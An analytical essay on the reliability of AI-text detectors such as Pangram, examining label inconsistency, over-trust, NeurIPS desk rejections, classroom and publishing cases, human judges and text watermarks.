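| Mixed | 100% human | Checks grammar with ChatGPT but doesn't paste its output into drafts |
| Mixed | 100% AI | Sometimes pasted in text that AI had edited, but has since stopped |
| AI | 44% AI | Doesn't use AI, but shows drafts to friends |

Taranto concluded that such "wildly inconsistent results" discredit any accusation based on a Pangram analysis. Jenna Russell, the doctoral student who led the study, told him that the researchers accuse nobody and report only aggregate trends. This defends the study's purpose but doesn't explain why the labels changed.

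The paper itself offers several partial explanations:

- All its results came from version 2 of Pangram, and the website had probably moved on to version 3 by the time Taranto used it.
- The researchers merged several of Pangram's own labels. Their "mixed" includes texts that Pangram rated "possibly AI" or "likely AI", so it covers doubtful cases as well as texts with two authors. It is less strange for two doubtful cases to come out in opposite directions than for a half-AI text to turn fully human.
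- They warn that stray metadata sometimes remained in the text of an article. Taranto may therefore not have scanned exactly the same words, and a few extra lines at the top can shift every window after them.

The change of version probably doesn't fully explain the difference. The paper lists flagged op-eds that, according to the researchers, got the same labels from versions 2 and 3.2. The list seems to include the op-ed that Taranto's scan rated 100% human.

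The episode shows that a label in the database was not a stable fact about an article. Requarth cites it as proof that the same detector can classify the same text differently on different days, but the detector's version had changed, and perhaps the text had too. The website's results match the writers' accounts better than the database's labels do. The writer who admitted to pasting in AI-edited text got 100% AI, and the one who said that no AI text went into the drafts got 100% human. The third case remains unresolved. Three op-eds are too few to show that the newer version is better in general, and the writers had reason to play down their use of AI.

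The researchers had other evidence that individual labels were unreliable. They ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI and 500 that it had labelled human. GPTZero gave the same label to about 98% of the human ones but only 78% of the AI ones. Where the two programs disagreed, either could be wrong. But someone who looks up a flagged article in the database sees only its label, not that another leading detector would not have flagged about one in five articles like it.

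Pangram has given users mixed messages about how far to rely on its labels. In its 2024 technical report, the company strongly discouraged using the classifier as the sole judge of academic integrity. In 2026 its chief executive, Spero, posted scans of a named journalist's work and called them "receipts". Two days later, Russell reminded people they could search the Maryland database for "AI slop". Spero told The Atlantic that the company calls a text AI-generated only because it is "extremely confident". People who follow these accounts are more likely to learn to trust a screenshot than to read the report's ethics section.

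### A label on every post

Pangram also offers a browser extension that labels posts on X, Reddit, LinkedIn, Medium and Substack as people scroll. The labels are red for AI, yellow for mixed or AI-assisted and green for human. In *How An AI Detector Made Me Trust People Less*, Watkins, who teaches at the University of Mississippi, describes using the extension for a week. Watkins stopped reading posts labeled red, became suspicious of yellow ones and mostly read green ones.

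Some of the red labels looked doubtful when checked more closely. One was on a post by Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies. The report behind the label rated the verdict "low confidence", but the label didn't show this, and Marcus seemed to be quoting someone. Another was on the first post of a thread, but Pangram classified the whole thread as human when Watkins pasted it in. A LinkedIn post also got a red label, although Pangram classified all but one of its paragraphs as human when they were scanned separately.

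Watkins calls these false positives, partly because the posts read like human writing and partly because critics of AI would be unlikely to use it. That evidence is weak, since nobody checked how the posts were written. The labels that changed when more of the text was included are a problem whoever wrote the posts. The red label's design encourages over-trust, because only readers who clicked on it would learn that Pangram's verdict was low-confidence.

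Green labels can mislead too. One person commented that the extension had labelled many of their essays 100% human, although they use AI assistance and disclose it. Watkins got simple texts past Pangram by generating them with Talkie, a language model trained on writing from before the 1930s. Someone who reads only green posts will still see the AI text that the detector misses, and its miss rate is usually higher than its false positive rate.

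Watkins is one person reporting on one week, but controlled experiments have also found that labels like these affect how people judge a text and its writer. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024), Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues gave online workers human and AI versions of rephrased passages, news summaries and persuasive essays. Without labels, the workers could not tell which was which. With labels, they preferred the texts marked "Human Generated" by more than 30%. If readers can't tell the difference themselves, they have little basis for noticing that a label is wrong.

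Jiaqi Zhu and a colleague at the University of Michigan showed more than 1,300 Americans AI-generated messages, such as an emailed apology. Participants told that AI had written a message described the sender as lazy and insincere, while those told that a person had written it found the sender genuine and thoughtful. Someone whose own apology is wrongly flagged as AI-written can presumably expect the same reaction as the first group's.

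### Do people defer to a machine's judgment?

In these experiments, researchers told people outright who had written a text, whereas a detector offers a fallible opinion that people can reject. No published experiment seems to have shown people a verdict from a program like Pangram or GPTZero and then measured how they judged the text.

The study closest to this question is *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers to detect deepfake news?*, a laboratory experiment in which students read news articles that combined human writing with text by GPT-2 and estimated how much of each article a person had written. Their pay depended on their accuracy, which was about 71% when they worked alone. They then received advice from ChatGPT, other participants or linguists, and they relied more on ChatGPT than on their peers. That is over-trust only if ChatGPT's advice was no better than their peers'.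 ChatGPT is also a general chatbot rather than a dedicated detector, and it gave estimates rather than accusing anyone of using AI.

There is better evidence on whether professionals correct a machine's mistakes. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors*, ran a preregistered trial with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's answer with a checklist that marked its five parts as right or wrong, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. The proposed grade was always wrong. For some teachers the checklist implied a grade of 8, so the 5 was too harsh. For others it implied 2, so the 5 was too generous. The researchers randomly told the teachers that either a colleague or an AI system had proposed the grade. They then measured how far the teacher's own grade was from the correct one:

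gap = |teacher's grade − correct grade|

A teacher who left the 5 alone would have a gap of 3.

| Proposed grade | Average gap, "colleague" | Average gap, "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.39 | 1.59 |
| Too generous | 1.93 | 1.81 |

After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated that the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points when the grade was too harsh, which is the source of their headline figure of 22%. Without that adjustment, the difference is 0.20 points, or about 14%. When the grade was too generous, the label made no statistically significant difference.

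Seeing a proposed grade affected teachers more than whether it was attributed to an AI or a colleague. The correct grade was easy to work out from the checklist, but when the proposed grade was too harsh, teachers removed only about half of the error on average. They removed slightly more than half when they thought a colleague had made it and slightly less than half when they thought an AI had.

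The effect seemed strongest among younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees, those in the humanities and those who felt confident with technology. The researchers caution that some of these differences could be due to chance, but nothing in the trial suggests that people who are good with software are better protected against it.

The teachers distrusted AI, but Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that this "didn't make them more vigilant". The researchers suggest that the teachers let the harsh grades stand because they thought the AI grader was competent. That explanation is doubtful, because after grading, the teachers on average rated the AI grader as less able than a colleague. In Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, Megalokonomou also says that telling people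 AI can be wrong isn't enough. That may be true, but the trial did not test a warning.

The results apply only partly to detectors. A false flag resembles the harsh grade in that both are machine errors that hurt a student, and teachers corrected those errors less often when they thought an AI had made them. But a teacher with a flagged essay has no checklist that shows the right answer, as the teachers in Greece did, and could therefore rely on the machine more.

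But a teacher can raise a grade by a point or two, whereas an accusation of cheating is closer to a yes-or-no decision. The AI grader in the trial was also wrong every time, so the trial can't show whether people trust detectors too much overall. A good detector is usually right, and deferring to it is usually the correct decision.

People may also be reluctant to act on a machine's verdict when it means accusing someone. PsyPost describes an experiment by Riccardo Loconte and colleagues in which 373 people read short accounts of real-life experiences along with an AI's prediction of whether each was true. The researchers told some participants that the AI was 54% accurate and others that it was 89% accurate. People followed the more accurate AI more closely, so they took some account of the stated accuracy. But they resisted its verdicts because they did not want to accuse people of lying.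 Teachers who know their students may feel the same reluctance, while anonymous accusers on social media probably feel much less.

### Distrusting a tool that has improved

Someone who judges Pangram by the detectors of 2023 can be as badly wrong as someone who treats every flag as proof. Suppose an editor thinks that detectors catch 99% of AI text but flag 61% of human text, the average rate for the TOEFL essays in 2023. A flag would then have a likelihood ratio of about 1.6 and raise a 10% suspicion that a text is AI-generated to only 15%. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, a flag should raise it to 99.9%.

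Requarth has publicly corrected a version of this mistake. In early April 2026, Requarth argued, partly from research on older tools such as the 2023 test of 14 detectors, that Pangram was probably decent for studying trends but unfit for judging a single text. On 17 April, Requarth added a note at the top of the article admitting that it was partly wrong and withdrawing the claim that detection is "only good for population-level work". Requarth still objects to how Spero publicly calls people out.

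The original argument remains below the correction, including the statement that detectors are systematically biased against non-native English speakers. Anyone who scrolls past the note or finds the article through a quotation will get the older view. The article's claim that no reputable study supports using a detector as the sole basis for an accusation holds up better. Greater accuracy doesn't refute it, because even a correct flag doesn't show how the writer used AI or whether the rules allowed it.

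People's own small tests of a detector can also lead them to trust it too little. A reader of Requarth's article gave Pangram passages by several writers, including Joan Didion and Jodi Picoult. The reader reported that the only passage it labeled human was a badly written newsletter post, and concluded that AI now gets the credit for good writing. But Pangram flagged almost none of the human-written texts that Jabarian and Imas gave it, and it would have flagged a large share of them if it usually mistook good prose for AI writing.

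Teachers can learn more about a detector by testing it on their own students' old work, as Reagle did, than on a few famous paragraphs, because student work is the kind of text they will scan. Scanning Reagle's whole sample, including the responses from after ChatGPT's release, cost about $30.

People who distrust every verdict also overlook how common AI text has become. The Columbia Journalism Review notes that journalists writing for publications including the New York Times and Fortune have admitted to using generative AI in the past year. So when a detector flags a newspaper article, an error is not the obvious explanation.

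Miles Brundage has said that many people are "vastly overconfident" in Pangram. Defenders such as Whitcomb and Chakrabarty point to its low error rates, but someone who accepts those rates can still be overconfident about a particular text. If Pangram flags every window of a 1,500-word essay that wasn't picked out by searching an archive, an editor can reasonably be 99% sure that a model wrote much of it. The editor would be overconfident to be as sure about a 60-word post with a red label, or to conclude from a flag that the writer came up with none of the ideas and didn't think them through.

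Users can make a similar mistake with clean results by taking them to mean that AI played no part in the work. In the essay that set out the revised view, summarised in The Human2AI's *Slate* (2026), Requarth argues that AI changes journalism most before anyone starts writing, in the research, the framing and the choice of stories. A reporter could leave all of that to a chatbot, write every sentence by hand and correctly get a score of 100% human for the prose.

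## What happened when institutions acted on the verdicts?

Institutions have rejected conference papers, given students zeros and cancelled a novel after a detector flagged the text. In the two cases with the best records, a machine-learning conference and a university course, a language model had probably produced much of the wording in most of the flagged texts. It is less certain that every flagged writer had broken a rule. Many of the conference authors had no right to appeal.

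### The NeurIPS rule and the first scan

NeurIPS has a separate track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting new results. In its 2026 call for these papers, NeurIPS required that people substantially write the final text, with AI used only for copy-editing and similar peripheral changes. Authors could still use AI in the underlying research. When submitting, they had to describe their AI use and attest that they had followed the rule. Breaking it could lead to desk rejection, which means rejection without review. The call didn't mention a detector or a threshold.

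The track's chairs justified the rule by the extra work that AI-generated arguments create for reviewers. These arguments are often slick and can differ from what their authors meant, so an author who submits one leaves reviewers to check it.

After submissions closed on 6 May, the NeurIPS chairs scanned 969 papers with Pangram 3.3.2. Of these, 273 (28.2%) got an AI score of 100%, meaning that Pangram flagged every window of text. The chairs found this surprisingly high and scanned other collections for comparison. One came from FAccT, a conference on the fairness and accountability of computer systems, whose papers resemble many position papers in style.

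| Papers | Number | Score of 50% or more | 90% or more | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAccT 2022 | 159 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| FAccT 2025 | 204 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| NeurIPS datasets track 2025 | 996 | 5.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| NeurIPS datasets track 2026 | 996 | 43.7% | 9.3% | 2.1% |
| NeurIPS position papers 2025 | 536 | 28.5% | 11.9% | 8.2% |
| NeurIPS position papers 2026 | 971 | 70.5% | 42.7% | 28.2% |

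The FAccT papers from 2022 predate ChatGPT, and none of them scored 50% or more, so Pangram doesn't simply flag academic argument as a genre. By the rule of three, up to 1.9% of such papers could still score that high, but the share scoring 90% or more is probably far smaller, because Pangram would have to misclassify nearly every window in a paper.

The table also shows how much depended on the track an author chose. *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia, 2026) describes main conference rules that don't require authors to mention using AI as an editing aid. Prose that could keep a paper out of the position paper track might therefore have been acceptable elsewhere at the same conference.

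### Shorter windows

Pangram can flag a window that is only partly AI text, so the chairs scanned the submissions again with windows of about 100 words. The share scoring 100% fell from 28.2% to 2.2%, and the share scoring 90% or more fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. The share scoring at least 50% fell much less, from 70.5% to 62.3%.

Some of the fall came about because the detector was less sensitive with the shorter windows. Of the ten test papers that ChatGPT wrote for the chairs, only seven still scored 90% or more, and none scored 100%.

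About 415 of the real submissions scored at least 90% on the first scan. If a model had written all of those in full, the results for these ten papers suggest that about 70%, or 290, would have scored that high again on the second scan, but only about 123 did. Ten papers are a small sample, and the true rate could be as low as 35%, but even then about 145 would have stayed at that level. Many of the 415 were therefore probably mixtures of human and AI prose, so the chairs were right not to act on the first scan.

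### Testing the edits that the rule allowed

The 2022 papers can't show how Pangram treats an author who used a chatbot only to copy-edit, as the rule allowed, because nobody copy-edited those papers with one. The chairs tested this separately by having GPT-5.5 alter a 100-word passage from each of ten FAccT papers in various ways. Proofreading and light copy-editing counted as clearly permissible. Changing the argument, or writing a passage from a one-sentence plan, counted as clearly impermissible. Heavy line editing, reorganising and translation fell in between.

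Pangram flagged the passages with clearly impermissible edits and none of those with permissible edits. The chairs also cut passages short and had the model finish them. Pangram never flagged a passage in which the model wrote 20% or less of the text.

Ten passages are too few to support desk rejections without appeal. If Pangram flagged one copy-edited passage in ten, a test of this size would still find no flags 35% of the time. Scattered errors like that wouldn't matter much, since they could never add up to 80% of a paper. The danger is that an author's own style, or the instructions they gave the chatbot, could trigger flags throughout their copy-edited prose. Suppose that 650 of the authors kept to the rule. If this happened to 1% of them, six or seven of the papers that the chairs acted on were compliant. If it happened to 10%, 65 were. The chairs' test can't distinguish between these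 possibilities.

Karr and colleagues found that Pangram 3.2 flagged 64% of old abstracts after a model rewrote them to improve the prose. If the chairs' edits had been of the same kind, the chance of no flags in ten would have been about 1 in 27,000, so the two studies must have tested different things. The chairs allowed the model only local polishing, while Karr's prompt set no such limit. This is a reason to worry about the instructions, because an author who types "improve this paragraph" into a chatbot could get either kind of edit and might sincerely call both copy-editing.

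Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia argue that this problem is general, because a detector estimates whether a model wrote the text, while most rules are about how someone worked. For example, a reviewer who pastes a confidential manuscript into a public chatbot and then writes the review by hand has broken the rules, but a detector won't flag the review. A reviewer who forms an opinion, drafts the review and has a model correct the English is doing something most venues allow, but that review is more likely to be flagged. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia want venues to test detectors on both permitted and prohibited ways of working, and to decide, before seeing any cases, how many compliant authors they are willing to flag.

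The NeurIPS chairs didn't announce such a rate, and they chose the shorter windows after seeing the scores. That change spared authors, but an organiser who adjusts the method after seeing the results could just as easily make it harsher.

Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia also warn that at plausible violation rates even a strong detector flags more compliant authors than violators. This warning applies less well here because violations in this track were common. Suppose that a detector catches 80% of violators and flags 5% of compliant authors. If 2% of 1,000 authors broke the rule, it would flag 16 violators and 49 compliant authors. If 30% broke it, the detector would flag 240 violators and 35 compliant authors.

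### Rejections and requests for proof

The chairs combined the scores from the shorter windows with what they knew about the authors.

| AI score | Further condition | Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None | Rejected without appeal | 77 |
| 80% or more | An author had several solo papers, at least one of them scoring this high, or had another desk rejection | Rejected without appeal | 79 |
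| 50% or more | The authors declared that they hadn't used AI, or declared nothing | Rejected without appeal | 22 |
| 80% to 90% | None | Asked for proof | 123 |

The 178 rejections were 18.4% of all submissions, and the requests for proof were another 12.7%. That percentage matches the share scoring at least 90% with short windows, but the two sets of papers differ. The 46 or so high scorers missing from the first row are presumably in the second and third, which have no upper limit.

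Judged by scores alone, the chairs were lenient, as they intended. With the shorter windows, Pangram flagged at least half the text of about 600 papers. The chairs acted on 301 of these, so roughly 300 went ahead. Nearly all of those 300 must have declared some AI use, because the chairs rejected papers at that level if the authors had denied using AI or said nothing about it. Honest disclosure seems to have protected many people from a rule that, read literally, they may have broken.

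The treatment of denials is harder to defend. An author who lied about using AI would declare "no AI", and so would an author who was falsely flagged. The declaration does little to separate the two, yet because of it, a score of 50% led to rejection without appeal. Probably few honest authors were rejected this way. If 300 submissions contained no AI text, then judging by the control papers, at most about six would have scored that high, and most likely zero or one. But the group had only 22 papers, so the chairs could have asked all the authors for drafts.

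The second row has a similar weakness. If someone has submitted several suspicious papers, it is reasonable to be more suspicious of each. But Pangram's errors may cluster on one author's papers, so a second flag adds less evidence than it seems to. At least 30 of these papers must have scored between 80% and 90%. Their authors got no chance to send drafts, while others with scores in that range did.

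Some critics also objected that the chairs' own papers scored between 24% and 69% on Pangram. None of those scores alone would have led to rejection, though a paper at 69% would have failed if its authors had declared no AI use. The scores support the view that middling results are common among careful researchers and don't prove misconduct, but they provide little evidence about papers scoring 90%.

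Desk rejection is not a severe penalty in itself. In 2025 the same track desk-rejected 140 of 657 papers, many because they belonged in another track, according to the NeurIPS review of that year. Rejected authors can submit elsewhere, and the chairs' post about the 2026 decisions names nobody. But a rejection under the AI rule carries an accusation, because every author had attested to following that rule.

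### Who should have to prove what?

The 123 authors had until 15 June to show they had complied. The chairs asked for an online copy of the paper with its version history and for three marked versions: one from before any AI editing, one from just after the heaviest AI editing, and the final paper. Authors also had to show that the AI edits had added no new substance and that people had checked the result. The chairs would consider equivalent evidence if authors gave good reasons.

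The chairs defended putting the burden on authors. A paper written with heavy but responsible use of AI often looks just like an irresponsible one, and the chairs thought it wrong that the research community should have to tell them apart. They said authors who want to use AI extensively should keep records, and they expect such audit trails to become normal. This is a reasonable rule for the future, but the 2026 call for papers had not told authors to keep drafts, so some who followed the rule on AI use may have had nothing to send.

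The request is also much easier to meet for innocent authors who had a chatbot polish their own draft than for those who never used AI. Authors who never used AI have no versions from before and after polishing to mark, so they have to rely on the chairs accepting something else. Given the scores, most of the 123 had probably used AI, but a procedure for catching errors ought to work for authors who hadn't, because they have the strongest complaint.

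The chairs don't seem to have published how many of the 123 cleared themselves, although final decisions were due on 24 September. The 80% threshold would look far too low if 40 authors had produced convincing drafts, and about right if only two had. Even then, the count could miss innocent authors who withdrew because they had no records or no time.

Another journal tried talking to authors instead. In August 2026 Nihar Shah, an editor-in-chief of Transactions on Machine Learning Research, picked ten papers that were due for desk rejection and invited their authors to discuss them. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026) reports that one author withdrew, one was too busy, one missed the appointment, and authors turned up for the other seven papers. In three of those seven cases, they couldn't answer basic questions about their paper, such as what problem it addressed or what a symbol meant.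 All ten papers were rejected.

Split among five NeurIPS chairs and assistant chairs, 123 such conversations would have meant about 25 each. That is a lot of work, but so is reading 123 dossiers. However, the conversations would have tested whether authors understood their papers, not whether a chatbot wrote them. An author can understand every line of a chatbot-written paper, which the NeurIPS rule still forbade. In *greCAPTCHA*, Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues (2026), including Shah, propose supervised exams on authors' own papers but warn against treating a poor result as automatic proof that someone broke a submission policy.

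### One professor's course

Joseph Reagle used Pangram on a much smaller scale, testing students' reading responses from a university course on communication in the digital age. In samples of 50 responses per term, the share that Pangram labeled AI or mixed rose unevenly from 6% in 2023 to 42% in autumn 2025, then dropped back to 6% in spring 2026.

That spring, Reagle scanned every response and told the students so. AI-written responses got a zero, and Reagle referred students who lied about them to the university's conduct office. Students also had to link to the version history of their writing, which Reagle checked with a program that analyses how a document developed.

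The fall from 21 flagged responses in 50 to three is too large to be chance. Enforcement may have led students to write for themselves again, or they may have got better at hiding AI use, and Reagle says that he doesn't know which. The required version histories are some evidence for the first explanation, because a student who wanted to cheat would have needed to produce a believable series of drafts as well as disguise the prose. But humanizers have sometimes evaded Pangram almost completely, and a student can fake a version history by retyping a chatbot's answer slowly with a few changes.

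The flagged share may also have fallen because the students most likely to use AI left, without anyone changing their habits. Reagle saw an unprecedented number of people drop the courses in the first week of term, after hearing about the AI policy. These departures are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Reagle describes them as happening over the past year, which included the autumn term when 42% of the sampled responses were flagged.

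The risk of punishing an honest student was low. Pangram flagged none of the 278 old responses from before ChatGPT, so by the rule of three it probably wrongly flags less than 1.1% of this kind of writing. Even at that rate, it would have wrongly flagged one or two of the 157 responses in spring 2026. The penalty for lying has the same flaw as the NeurIPS rule on declarations, since an honest student who is wrongly flagged will also deny using AI. But the course required a version history from everyone, so this student would already have one to show.

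Reagle's teaching evaluations that spring were also the lowest since at least 2019, which Reagle attributes partly to resentment of the policing. Reagle concluded that the approach "isn't tenable" and plans to replace the polished responses in autumn 2027 with short questions or observations about the readings and easy in-class quizzes. The quizzes could also help show whether students in 2026 had merely hidden their AI use, because those who had would presumably struggle with them.

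### Books and ghostwriting

Publishers have been less open about how they use detectors. The Week, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, says they have put strict AI clauses into contracts and rely on Pangram to vet manuscripts. But the five largest publishers have been reluctant to take a general position on AI. Many writers think a clause that depends on the author's honesty is too weak to work.

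The best-known cancellation is *Shy Girl*, a horror novel by Mia Ballard that Hachette withdrew days before its American release in 2026. The Atlantic reported that a Pangram result was part of the reason. Ballard denied using AI to write the book, and said that an acquaintance who edited an earlier, self-published version had used it.

A detector can't test that explanation. If the acquaintance had a chatbot rewrite chapters, Pangram would flag them just as it would if Ballard had generated them. A publisher that doesn't want to sell AI prose may not need to know who put it there, but the author's reputation depends on it. The original drafts and the correspondence with the editor could settle the question.

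The case of the ghostwriter Sally McGraw is smaller and even less clear. A prospective client ran her writing sample through several detectors. McGraw, who has written nonfiction professionally for more than 20 years, told NPR that she had used no AI and believes she lost the job of writing a full book proposal because of the flags. The client confirmed screening the sample but said that the results didn't decide her choice and that she picked another writer for experience and fit. McGraw was paid for her samples. She assured the client that the work was her own but didn't press the point because she considered the job minor.

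Both accounts could be sincere, since a client may choose based on experience and still have doubts about a flagged writer. Nobody can judge how reliable the flags were without the names of the detectors and the sample.

McGraw could at least deny the charge, because the client told her about it. Many editors would say nothing. Neil Clarke, who edits the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, told NPR that suspect submissions "should end in rejection, not an accusation". The magazine had to close to submissions temporarily in early 2023, after the monthly number doubled from about 1,100. Clarke doesn't screen manuscripts with detectors himself but thinks some could help overwhelmed editors if they check the findings. His advice protects writers from public shame, but a writer whom a detector repeatedly misjudges could be rejected for years without learning why.

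Detectors also affect writers who have not been rejected. McGraw now avoids em dashes and some sentence constructions, and sometimes leaves out a comma to make her prose seem more human. The Week quotes the journalist Alex Kirshner, who runs all his work through Pangram before publication and has rewritten sentences to pass its check. The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, compared the atmosphere to a witch hunt.

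### Why some decisions were fairer than others

Reagle's course had the best safeguards, mostly because Reagle set them up before the students started writing. The students knew that their work would go through Pangram and which records they had to keep. The NeurIPS authors knew the rule, but they didn't know that the chairs would scan for breaches, and they learned which records they needed only after submitting. If the call for papers had announced the scan, fewer authors might have submitted AI prose, and the innocent ones could have saved their drafts.

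The right to reply matters most where the detector's verdict is least reliable. NeurIPS invited replies on most papers scoring from 80% to 90% and on none scoring 90% or more. That makes sense if only the score is in doubt, but a high score doesn't show whether an author had a model write the paper or polish a finished draft. An author with a score of 95% and a complete set of drafts would have had a better case than one with 82% and no drafts, but only the second could have been invited to reply.

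How sure an institution needs to be also depends on the penalty. If p is the probability that the writer broke the rule, a penalty is justified only when

p ÷ (1 − p) > harm of punishing an innocent writer ÷ harm of letting a guilty one go

A teacher who thinks wrongly giving a zero for one reading response is ten times as bad as missing a cheat needs to be about 91% sure the student cheated. A publisher that thinks wrongly ending a novelist's career is 1,000 times as bad as printing some AI prose needs to be 99.9% sure. A flag from a very good detector can provide that much certainty about whether a model produced the wording, but not about whether the writer broke a rule that permits some AI help or whether someone else added the AI text. Before imposing a penalty that severe, an institution has to investigate further, as the Caine Prize did when it interviewed the winner and had an investigator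 examine the drafts.

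## What would people rely on without detectors?

Without detectors, schools, editors and readers would still suspect some texts of being AI-generated and would have to judge them by other methods. Discouraging detectors therefore helps only if those methods mislead people less. Most people judging by eye do little better than chance, although a panel of heavy chatbot users has matched a leading detector. Watermarks, which are hidden signals that AI companies put into their models' text, can't yet replace detectors, because much AI text has none and few people can check for them. Drafts and interviews can settle cases that no program can, but they take a lot of time and work only when someone can ask the writer for them.

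### How well people judge by eye

The largest study of unaided judgement used language models from before ChatGPT. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, asked 4,600 people whether a person or an AI had written profiles of the kind found on job, dating and holiday-rental sites. In the main experiments, people were right 50% to 52% of the time. Paying them for correct answers didn't make them more accurate, and neither did telling them after each answer whether they had been right.

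The participants agreed with one another more often than chance would explain, so they shared the same wrong rules. They took grammatical mistakes, long words and unusual word pairs as signs of AI, although all three were more typical of the human profiles. They also took mentions of family as a sign of a human author, although AI profiles contained them just as often. When the researchers picked out AI profiles that fitted these expectations, people rated 66% of them as human, compared with 52% of the profiles written by humans. Readers who treat mistakes in English as a sign of AI will suspect people who learned it as a second language, even without using a detector.

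Practice with feedback may help people recognize AI-generated text. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of passages of about 100 words, one by a person and one by the model GPT-4o, and asked which was human. Those who learned the right answer after each pair were correct 65% of the time, against 55% for those who didn't. Both groups were about equally confident on average, but the people without feedback made the most mistakes when they felt surest, and did worse than guessing at the highest confidence level. One reason was that they tended to assume the more readable passage was the human one.

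A teacher could repeat this exercise with old student essays and AI-written counterparts. It would probably lower the teacher's confidence in spotting AI text more than it would improve their accuracy. Even 65% accuracy is far too low to justify accusing anyone, and the task was easier than real life because one of the two passages was always written by a human.

The best human readers are much better than this. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) began with five freelancers and 60 articles, half from American newspapers and magazines and half by GPT-4o. The four freelancers who never used chatbots for writing wrongly flagged about half of the human articles as AI-generated, yet rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. The fifth, who edited chatbot text every day, was almost perfect.

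The researchers then recruited four more people with similar experience, who did about as well, and gave the five experts another 240 articles. Some of the new AI articles came from other models, and some had been paraphrased or run through a humanizer. The majority vote of the five was correct for 299 of the 300 articles.

The last column of the table applies Bayes' rule to an article that a reader already thinks is 10% likely to be AI-generated.

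| Judge | AI articles caught | Human articles flagged | After a flag, 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancers who didn't write with chatbots (first 60 articles) | 57% | 52% | 11% |
| GPT-4o, asked to judge | 71% | 6.7% | 54% |
| One expert, on average | 87% | 5.6% | 63% |
| Pangram, early 2025 | 98% | 2% | 84% |
| Five experts voting | 99% | 0% | at least 85% |

The panel wrongly flagged none of the 150 human articles, which is consistent with a false positive rate of up to 2%. Pangram's 2% rate came from three false flags. Newer versions of Pangram have done far better in larger tests, but nobody seems to have compared them with a panel like this.

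Some experts did much worse individually than the panel did by vote. One caught only five of the 30 articles by OpenAI's o1-pro and none of the humanized ones. Another flagged 30% of the human articles in one round. A publisher that relies on a single experienced editor may therefore get a much weaker judge than the panel's result suggests, and won't know how reliable that editor is without testing them.

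Few people have access to such a panel. The researchers paid each reader $2 per article, so five opinions cost $10. A university that receives 100,000 papers a year would pay $1 million, assuming it could find enough readers. A publisher deciding whether to cancel a novel could easily afford the panel, and unlike a classifier, the readers would give written reasons that the author could answer.

The experts were all native English speakers judging mainstream American journalism. They relied heavily on formulaic structure and words such as "vibrant" and "crucial" as signs of AI writing. Kenyan writers such as Olang' say they share some of these habits with chatbots, so the panel might misjudge them too.

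### Worse tools that people already use

If the companies behind the best detectors withdrew them, people would still have their copies of the free ones. Stowe and Patil found that most free detectors flag far too much human writing. They also miss a lot of AI text. On Russell and colleagues' articles, the free detector Binoculars caught 67% of the AI text at its more sensitive setting, but only 7% of the humanized articles.

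Some teachers ask a chatbot whether it wrote a student's essay. *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* (Gaba and De Cristofaro, 2026) is a study of 3,789 Reddit posts about AI in schools. In one post, a student says that a teacher asked ChatGPT this question and it answered yes. The student then had to explain how AI works to several teachers and school board members. Nobody can check an anonymous post, but the method doesn't work, because ChatGPT has no record of what it wrote for other people.

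Asking a chatbot to judge the style of a text is more reasonable. GPT-4o had some skill at this in Russell's test, though it caught only 7% of the humanized articles. *Frontier models need only one text* found that newer models are much better. A teacher using a chatbot may not know which of these two things they are asking for.

Gaba and De Cristofaro found that 77% of the posts about detectors expressed negative emotion, compared with 63% of the others. They conclude that detectors cause emotional harm, mostly to students. But the posts can't show that detectors were the cause, since students accused of cheating will be upset whatever prompted the accusation. The student whose teacher asked ChatGPT went through the same ordeal without a detector. The posts also end in 2024, so most of them concern older tools.

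### How a watermark works

A language model usually has several acceptable choices for the next word, and a random number determines which one it uses. A watermark replaces that random number with one calculated from a secret key and the preceding few words. The text reads the same, but anyone with the key can check whether the word choices match it.

A simplified version shows how the check works. Suppose that the key and the preceding words assign every possible next word a 0 or a 1, as if by tossing a coin. The model draws two candidate words in the usual way and keeps the one marked 1. If both have the same mark, it picks either. About half the words in a human text will be marked 1, because the writer doesn't know the key. If the model's two candidates differ 40% of the time, about 60% of the words in its text will be marked 1. For a text of N words, the evidence is

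z = (words marked 1 − N ÷ 2) ÷ (√N ÷ 2)

A typical watermarked text of 200 words has z = 2.8, which about one human text in 400 would reach by chance. At 1,000 words, z is 6.3, which fewer than one human text in a billion would reach. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, a more elaborate method that Google DeepMind published in 2024.

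A watermark's false positive rate can be calculated and doesn't depend on the writer's style. People who write plainly, formally or in a second language all have the same tiny chance of matching the key, which no detector that judges prose can guarantee.

A watermark is weak wherever the model has little choice. Only one word can follow "Principia" in the title of Newton's book, so that word carries no signal. Most computer code also leaves little choice. Editing a single word can destroy several marks, because each mark depends on the words before it. If each mark depends on its own word and the four before it, and someone changes a quarter of the words at random, only (3/4)⁵, or 24%, of the marks remain intact.

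Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that, in OpenAI's own tests, its watermark check caught about 80% of watermarked 200-token passages when set to flag 1% of unmarked text, but 17% after someone changed a quarter of the words. The likelihood ratio falls from about 80 to 17, so a flag would raise a 10% suspicion to 90% before the edits and 65% after them. On short passages, a watermark flag is much weaker evidence than a flag from Pangram, although a longer text or a stricter threshold would improve it.

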